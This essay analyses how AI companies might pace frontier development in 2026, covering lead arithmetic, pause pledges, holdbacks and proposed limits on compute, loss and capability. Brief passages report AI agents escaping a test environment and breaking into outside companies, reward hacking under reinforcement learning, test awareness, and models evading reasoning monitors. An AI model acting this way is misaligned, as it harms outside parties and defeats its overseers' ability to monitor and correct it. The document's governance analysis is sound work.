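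Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can at first make it harder for firms to stop together. If both plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and quick detection strengthens this temptation by shortening the wait. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks the other is only 8 per cent likely to be reasonable, and the hazard is 1 a year. The firms can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race. Either firm will dare to stop first only if news takes less than 7 months.

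## What happens when one developer slows down

A developer that slows down first risks doing so alone. If no rival follows, it can use its lead to do safety work and speed up again before anyone overtakes it, or it can stop competing and let others develop the most capable AI. The size of its lead limits how much time either choice can gain directly.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a developer is L months ahead of its nearest rival, meaning that the rival would need L months at full speed to reach the developer's present position. The developer slows to a fraction s of full speed, and the rival doesn't slow at all. Every month the gap shrinks by 1 − s months, so the rival catches up after

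L / (1 − s) months

In each of those months the developer gives up 1 − s months of progress. By the time the rival draws level, the developer has given up

(1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L months

The frontier is then L months behind where it would have been, whatever speed the developer chose. With a six-month lead, the results are:

| Developer's speed | Rival catches up after | Progress made meanwhile | Time gained |
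|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 months | 18 months' worth | 6 months |
| 90 per cent speed | 60 months | 54 months' worth | 6 months |

A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a complete halt but delays AI by no more time. Once the rival has caught up, it sets the frontier, and the developer can't delay AI any further by going slowly.

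In his September essay, Amodei applied the same limit to countries. If American companies slow down together, the limit is their lead over Chinese developers. For example, a company might be three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. It could delay by three months on its own before a rival caught up, or by nine months if all the American companies slowed down with it.

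Amodei also wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. But in a second essay in November, he wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By his figures, no single company has a long enough lead to provide that extra time.

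The calculation assumes that the rival can move as fast as the leader. If the rival's speed is r, it catches up after L / (r − s) months, and the time gained is L × (1 − s) / (r − s). For example, if American companies had a nine-month lead and slowed to half speed while Chinese companies moved at 80 per cent, the Chinese companies would catch up after 30 months, and the slowdown would gain 15 months. This is one reason for Amodei to combine pacing with continued controls on chip exports. A slowdown can also make the rival faster, since customers who want the best model will spend their money with whoever sells it.

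### Building a lead in order to spend it

Some people conclude that careful developers should first get further ahead. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would most like everyone to pause, or failing that, the most safety-minded companies, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). If neither happens, his "plan C" is for those companies to build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, work on its safety, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Decker (2026) argues similarly in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, that developers can accept delays and costly precautions only if they have a lead and some market power.

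Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that plan C is functionally the same as plain racing by people who think they are the good guys. An example shows how much of this is right. Suppose a developer would reach a dangerous level of capability in month 24 and its rival in month 27. If the developer sprinted, it could get there in month 21 and have six months instead of three to study the dangerous model before the rival had one. But the rival would still arrive in month 27, so the world would gain no time. If the sprint also made the rival arrive three months sooner, the developer would again have only three months, and dangerous AI would exist three months earlier.

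Plan C is therefore a bet that a sprint won't speed up the rival much, and that the developer will actually stop when it gets there. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects this description of Anthropic and says its "Race to the Top" means setting an example that others copy. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that the example works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic could set the example from second place without also pulling everyone towards superintelligence.

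### Dropping out, or stopping to see who follows

A leader that drops out for good directly delays the frontier by L months, the length of its lead. Slowing down until its closest rival catches up would cause the same delay, because that rival takes over at the same time in both cases. A developer in second place that drops out doesn't directly delay the frontier at all. The case for dropping out therefore depends on how it would influence other people.

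Supporters call this "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, defends it on moral grounds, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, adds that whoever stops should tell everyone else to stop too. Such warnings may have had some effect. In September, the heads of the AI companies agreed on a slower pace shortly after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly warned of the danger. But the companies were also dealing with security failures and a coming election, so nobody can tell how much the resignation contributed.

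Dropping out also has a drawback that the arithmetic doesn't include. If the developers who worry most about safety leave, those who remain at the frontier will worry less about it on average.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle option in which one company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to products and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend), and resumes training if no other company joins the pause. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. If it had a six-month lead and paused for three months without anyone joining, it would resume with three months of lead left. If the others did join, it would keep whatever lead it had at that point.

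This would suit developers in a stag hunt, who want to slow down but need reassurance that others will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rivals would use the three months to catch up. Irving also concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and companies tend not to act on evidence like that.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has held back a product and has also promised to hold back in the future. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company could arguably have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but waited because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the race started anyway. Amodei said the delay had "real commercial consequences".

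In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models' dangerous capabilities increased. The company pledged to pause training if those capabilities exceeded the safeguards it could put in place, regardless of what rivals did. According to Amodei, other companies published their own policies within months.

The pledge lasted 29 months. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", lists of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on (Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) lists four later versions, the latest in effect from July 8.

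Kaplan's reason would have applied in 2023 too, since Anthropic had competitors then. The difference was that the models had since come closer to the levels where keeping the pledge might mean giving something up. A company that can rewrite its promise alone will keep it only while it wants to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since promised, in an October 19 roadmap, a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027.

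### From July to November 2026

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared the same month. Of the 1,134 people who had signed it by July 28, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to a copy of the signatory list. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

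The signatories asked only for the tools to slow down, writing that society "may need the option to buy time". They did not promise to slow down or ask any company to do so. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials.

Amodei's first essay followed on September 12. He was worried that AI was helping to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Once outside evaluators were at work, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

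By Berkowitz's timing, Musk, who had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed in the early afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through. One of those details was how much to slow down, and none of the three gave a figure.

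The law Amodei outlined on November 30 had five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how well a model can predict text.

Amodei supports pacing but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise depends wholly on the company's own judgement, and he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind.

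### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

Both companies had by then delayed some of their work without waiting for a law.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that lacked stricter security | Until the security was in place |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Training with rewards for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
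| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | No end date |
| November 30 | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pauses to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, at which a model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The two-week pause had ended by August 18, so it must have begun by about August 4, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026). OpenAI kept the largest run on hold while it did smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards, according to The Stack.

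OpenAI says its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitors, though the share varies widely between tasks. Altman said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI could therefore announce the pause without immediately giving up any product, although investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

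Altman's decision in September not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is weaker evidence of restraint. It spared the company some pressure from new shareholders, but it didn't in itself delay any model.

Anthropic's six-week delay was mainly to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to any incident, and said it could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also held back some releases because its programs for spotting misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model.

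If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead only if all progress stopped. Progress didn't stop, because the company can keep improving existing models and looking for better methods while the next one waits. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little or help the company's reputation, or they may have been reacting to that weekend's rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking.

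The 14-day wait is a trial of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require at first. The table compares the two for a company with a three-month lead. It assumes that new models would otherwise come six months apart and that each wait adds its full length to that gap. The second assumption overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Average speed | Three-month lead lasts |
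|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 3.5 years |
| 60 days | 75% | 12 months |
| 90 days | 67% | 9 months |

Anthropic could keep up the short wait alone for years, but it would gain very little time each year. Häggström counts six more generations of models before AI escapes control, so waiting 14 days for each would delay that point by 84 days, which he thinks is hopelessly inadequate. The longer waits would gain the same three months much sooner and then leave Anthropic level with its rival, which would explain why Amodei wants them to apply to everyone.

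### Evaluators inside the company

The step that Anthropic adopted most fully, hosting outside evaluators, does little to reduce its lead. METR, the biological-risk group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have staff inside the company. In Amodei's plan, such evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

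Without outside evaluators, rivals and governments can't learn what a company is doing with models it hasn't released, and rivals have no reason to join a pause that only insiders can see. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, however, and their access may not last. Anthropic invited its evaluators and no law yet requires it to keep them, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away.

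### Whether the companies meant it

On September 12, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to limit the pace of frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. The AI Daily Brief noted that critics had made the same point about the employees' statement in July, saying the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

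The companies' best reply is that a company three months ahead can slow down alone for only three months before it loses its lead. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. But these limits don't justify refusing to slow down at all, and Altman himself said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety. Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge, and OpenAI had paused its largest run before he made it. Both companies have shown that they will delay work by weeks, but neither has yet given up its competitive position, and Anthropic won't adopt even the 60-day wait alone.

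Regulatory capture means an industry steers the rules to its own benefit. A slowdown gives AI companies two opportunities to do this. Tests and audits cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost a big one. And if all the leading companies slow down together, each can spend less on new models without losing customers to the others, as in a cartel.

Anthropic has answered the first charge by pointing to California's SB 53, a safety disclosure law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The company supported that exemption and proposed an early version of it, and it says that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are its customers. But a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October is evidence for the charge. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wasn't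 sure it would be better than no bill. A month later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that following the rules should not shield AI companies from liability.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers from competition, as the cartel charge claims, depends on its form. A limit on the most capable models holds back the leaders first and lets smaller rivals catch up, so a leader that only wanted protection would have little reason to want it. A waiting period that binds everyone equally would preserve the leaders' position. Either rule could enrich the companies that asked for it and still make AI safer, so proof of a selfish motive wouldn't settle whether the rule was good.

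Critics can also point out that in November OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. These releases are consistent with pacing as Amodei defines it, because pacing doesn't halt training or technical progress. Models released in November also reflect training decisions made months earlier, so a slowdown in the autumn might not affect releases until 2027. This delay also means the companies can't yet cite a gap in their releases as evidence that they have slowed.

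### How to tell that a company has slowed

From outside, a pause for safety can look just like a training run that is going badly. According to 刘, some readers of OpenAI's August announcement suspected that the company was passing off a bad run as a pause, and wondered whether other companies would start to explain their failures the same way. Test scores won't soon show the difference, because a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 7 per cent at most, and METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up had a margin of error too wide to reveal a change that small.

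Better evidence would start with a plan written before the slowdown. If evaluators had seen that OpenAI intended to start its largest run in August, that the chips were ready and that earlier runs had gone well, they could confirm that the company held back something it was able to build. They would then need to find out how the company used its chips and researchers instead, because a company that stops one training run and gives the compute to an equally ambitious one hasn't slowed down.

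Anthropic has given some figures on the staff it has reassigned. Between April and early September it moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026). It later moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work, and in November it was moving more than 100 others. To judge how these moves affected its speed, outsiders would also need to know how many people still build more capable models and how much of their work AI now does. If AI does more of the work, those people could get more research done even if their number fell by a tenth.

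The 14-day wait is easier to check. Evaluators with access to the company's records could see which model did each piece of research and when. They could also compare the share of compute that goes to making models more capable before and after an announced slowdown. The public would still depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish, as it did when Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment.

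Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Under predictable pacing, a company would say in advance what would make it stop, so that others could check whether it did. The most convincing sign would be a company keeping to such a rule while a rival overtook it. Anthropic dropped its own rule in February, before the rule had been tested in this way.

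## Which quantity to limit, and where the effort goes instead

The predictable pacing that Adler asked for requires a rule that limits something measurable. Developers who still want better AI will put more effort into whatever the rule doesn't limit, so limiting one quantity works well only if the others are poor substitutes for it.

Developers can already substitute one kind of training for another, because they can improve a model either in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or in reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards success at tasks. Suppose a developer spends P on pretraining and R on reinforcement learning, and its model's capability is P^0.6 × R^0.4 (the exponents are invented). With a budget of 100, it gets the most capable model by spending 60 on pretraining and 40 on reinforcement learning. The table shows what happens if a rule limits pretraining to 30.

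| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, budget of 100 | 60 | 40 | 51 |
| Limit, savings unspent | 30 | 40 | 34 |
| Limit, savings moved to reinforcement learning | 30 | 70 | 42 |
| Limit, budget of 200 | 30 | 170 | 60 |

By moving the money, the developer recovers about half of what it lost to the limit. If it wants better AI enough to double its budget, it passes its original level, although it would have reached 102 without the limit.

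### Training compute

Most early proposals limited the compute used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on frontier developers, also use a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, and often far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports this, along with a prediction by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if nothing restrained its research. A limit at that level would have prevented little of Anthropic's progress this year. Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for safety duties to 10^25, but better methods may eventually bring frontier models under that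 too.

Compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. Larsen and Dean would therefore cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

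A company could respond by buying more chips. With a 15 per cent cap, the company in the illustration would start with less than a quarter of its former research compute. If its total compute tripled every year, its research compute would return to the former amount in about 16 months. The extra customers it served in the meantime would help pay for the chips.

### Perplexity and loss

OpenAI's leaders want to measure how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the fourth root of that, a kind of average, is about 0.35. Perplexity, a measure of prediction, is one divided by this average, or about 2.83. The model predicted as well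 as if it had narrowed each choice to 2.83 equally likely tokens.

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, here 1.04. Lower numbers mean better prediction, and a model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Researchers measure pretraining loss on the raw model, before reinforcement learning.

The OpenAI values below come from 机器之心, except the first, which is from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The last column converts them into average probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

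| OpenAI model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | About 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Models with slightly different losses can differ greatly in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, whereas OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

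### What OpenAI proposed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss values on November 22 and argued that all developers should use this measure. Loss captures a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't max out as ordinary tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased model is already about halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss to that range.

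OpenAI's chief scientist proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a replacement for today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He also didn't say who would decide whether developers had met the milestone.

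Altman and Brockman's essay of November 30 added that the limits should be on how capable AI is relative to people, and that they could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The essay calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", but there is no agreed way to convert perplexity into human ability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Governments that wanted to keep AI within a certain distance of human ability would therefore need other tests to measure that distance. Constantin notes that the essay does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Those omissions matter most if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where companies won't keep a promise unless breaking it is penalized.

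### Comparing companies

Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's losses. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the fact that these values are far below OpenAI's doesn't show that Claude predicts text better.

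Differences in how companies divide text make the comparison even harder. David Manheim explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are then 0.90 and 0.69, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company.

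Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees told critics that an adjustment would be easy. The companies would also need to use the same test text, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could prepare fairly easily. The text would have to stay secret. Developers normally want high test scores, but under a limit they would want their models to predict the text badly, and if they knew its contents, they could leave similar material out of training.

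### Why Kaplan would not rely on loss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but argues that limiting loss alone would work poorly, partly because developers could raise it while giving up almost nothing. They could change the last part of pretraining, add other training goals, or use a method that doesn't predict tokens one at a time. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. A company that wanted to lower a finished model's score, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

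In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gave the letter Z no chance of appearing would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a new way of dividing text, or a new training goal, was a trick or ordinary research. Manheim nevertheless thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

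Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. He compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score for a finished model.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

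A limit on loss at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most.

Developers made this substitution when no rule required it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies turned to reinforcement learning in this period and produced o1 and o3. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its public index began rising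 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at roughly the time of the change. A limit on loss near GPT-4's level would have done little to stop the move to reinforcement learning or the faster progress.

In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before since the start of the year, while growth in capability index scores had not sped up nearly as much. So nobody can be confident how much capability a given limit on loss would allow.

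### Whether the substitute is more dangerous

Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe, because companies would train smaller raw models and use much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and if one rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developer intended.

Kaplan's evidence includes four Claude models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. In an automated check for bad behaviour, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. The comparison also doesn't settle the question, because it varies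 the raw model and his warning is about the amount of reinforcement learning. A better test would give the same raw model different amounts of reinforcement learning.

Better pretraining also carries a danger. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read this reasoning miss more. Pachocki's proposal is mainly meant to address this problem. Kaplan accepts that the problem exists but expects better pretraining to produce better monitors as well. If both are right about the dangers, limiting one stage of training and shifting the effort to the other is unsafe, whichever stage is limited.

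Larsen and colleagues suspect that today's raw models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. They still favour a limit on loss, as a starting point that companies could amend. That seems reasonable if the companies would amend it, but if they treated the first limit as sufficient, the risk from reinforcement learning would become much more serious.

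### Limiting scores on tests

A limit on the capability index would cover gains from both stages of training. But a company can measure a model's full score only once the model exists, and by then staff could misuse it or thieves could steal it. According to an online reference entry on *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so outsiders can't easily check it.

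Tests also become less informative as models improve. If the best models pass nearly every task, the score stops rising even if their ability doesn't, and a limit set just above that score would never take effect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research, on which recursive self-improvement depends, are becoming harder to measure.

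### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei's proposed speed limit would restrict what companies do with a model after training it, by making them wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help with AI research. Anthropic's 14-day trial applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

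In effect, the rule sets a minimum age for the models that do research. The faster AI improves, the further these models fall behind the newest, so a fixed wait slows research most during the runaway acceleration that Amodei wants to prevent. If capability doubled every six months, a three-month wait would leave researchers with models about 70 per cent as capable as the newest. If it doubled every month, their models would be only an eighth as capable.

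In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better, because it slows development immediately, although they think a lag has larger long-term benefits. They also discuss a freeze, which would bar any model above a chosen level of capability from AI research.

During a wait, a company can still use older models, run more copies of them, hire researchers and buy chips. It might also describe a new model as a minor update that doesn't advance the frontier. SB 27, a bill introduced in California on December 8, avoids that argument by starting the wait when a developer last changed the model's weights. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer could meanwhile test the model, sell it and use it for safety and security. But safety research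 sometimes produces methods that also make models more capable, and unless the wait covers customers, a rival could rent the new model and use it for AI research before its maker could.

### Holding back one skill

Developers may find selective restraint easier to accept because it leaves most of a model's growth alone. But general ability can make up for much of what a developer removes. In a hypothetical example, a developer's last model passed 30 per cent of the tasks on a hacking test. The next model would pass 90 per cent, or 80 per cent if the developer removed material about cyberattacks from the training data.

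The removal would double the share of tasks the new model failed, from 10 to 20 per cent. This could matter in a long attack that needed, say, five such tasks in a row. If success on each were independent, the model would complete the attack 33 per cent of the time instead of 59 per cent. But its predecessor would complete it only 0.2 per cent of the time. The actual effect would depend on how much of the model's hacking ability came from the removed material, and how much from general skill at reading code, finding faults and trying again.

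The developer would give up little if customers still got a much better model. To keep the model's hacking ability at its earlier level, the developer would probably have to limit its programming ability too, which customers pay for. Removing material from the training data may work better for dangers that depend on rare facts than for those that depend on general problem-solving. The removal is also easier to undo once a company publishes a model's weights, because other people can then train the missing skill back in.

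### Several limits together

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitors, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Each limit discussed here covers something that another misses.

| What the rule limits | What it restrains | Where effort can still go |
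|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | Very large runs | Better methods, more experiments |
| Pretraining loss | Stronger raw models | Reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | Stronger finished models, however made | Skills that the tests miss |
| Share of compute for research | Experiments and training of every kind | More chips in total, better use of the permitted share |
| Use of new models for research | AI rapidly improving AI | Older models, human researchers |

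Limiting both loss and capability scores would close the gap that o1 and o3 went through. Also capping research compute would restrict work before it produced a model. Even with all five limits in place, companies would be free to look for better methods and save them for later.

Most of the monitoring would rely on detailed reports of what each company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs these reports, because without them a company could use unmonitored chips to break the rule. The same reports could support several limits, so monitoring two limits might take much less than twice the work of monitoring one.

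The accounts have to be accurate, though. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record the chip time each job uses, but they concede that a company under strong pressure to cheat could defeat their basic audit. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the rule allows. Limits on loss would also require auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and to train the model further to find abilities it doesn't show.

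Auditors with this access would learn many of a company's most valuable secrets. Pachocki hesitated even to publish OpenAI's loss values, because they show competitors where the company stands. Such monitoring is also practical for only a few companies. SB 27 would impose both a research compute cap and a waiting period from April 2027, but only on developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Researchers and investors who found those rules too slow could move to an exempt company.

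## Why a limit gets cheaper to break

A limit weakens with age, even if it covers the right quantity and every large company obeys it, because breaking it gets cheaper. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, used this trend to argue against very long bans:

1. Developers will eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, judging by Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing the human brain does.
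2. The price of computing keeps falling.
3. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed, and small groups can find them.
4. Whoever builds such AI could become immensely rich, so some of those who can afford it will try.
5. A ban can therefore last more than a few decades only if somebody watches ever more people, ever more closely, in every country.

In 2023, 10^24 operations cost about $1 million. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, better hardware might undo the increase within a decade. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given result had also halved about every nine months. Barnett compared countries' incentive to break a ban to the incentive that sustains tax havens, and concluded that a very long ban would plausibly need a "global police state". A slowdown of a few years might end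 before most of the fall in costs happened, so its prospects depend heavily on how fast costs fall.

### Current rates

Chips have recently improved faster than Barnett assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more computing power each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate the price of computing halves every 1.7 years, compared with about every 2.5 years in an older data set from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. The price barely fell until mid-2024, then dropped quickly as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A government that kept new generations off the market would therefore prevent most of the fall in price.

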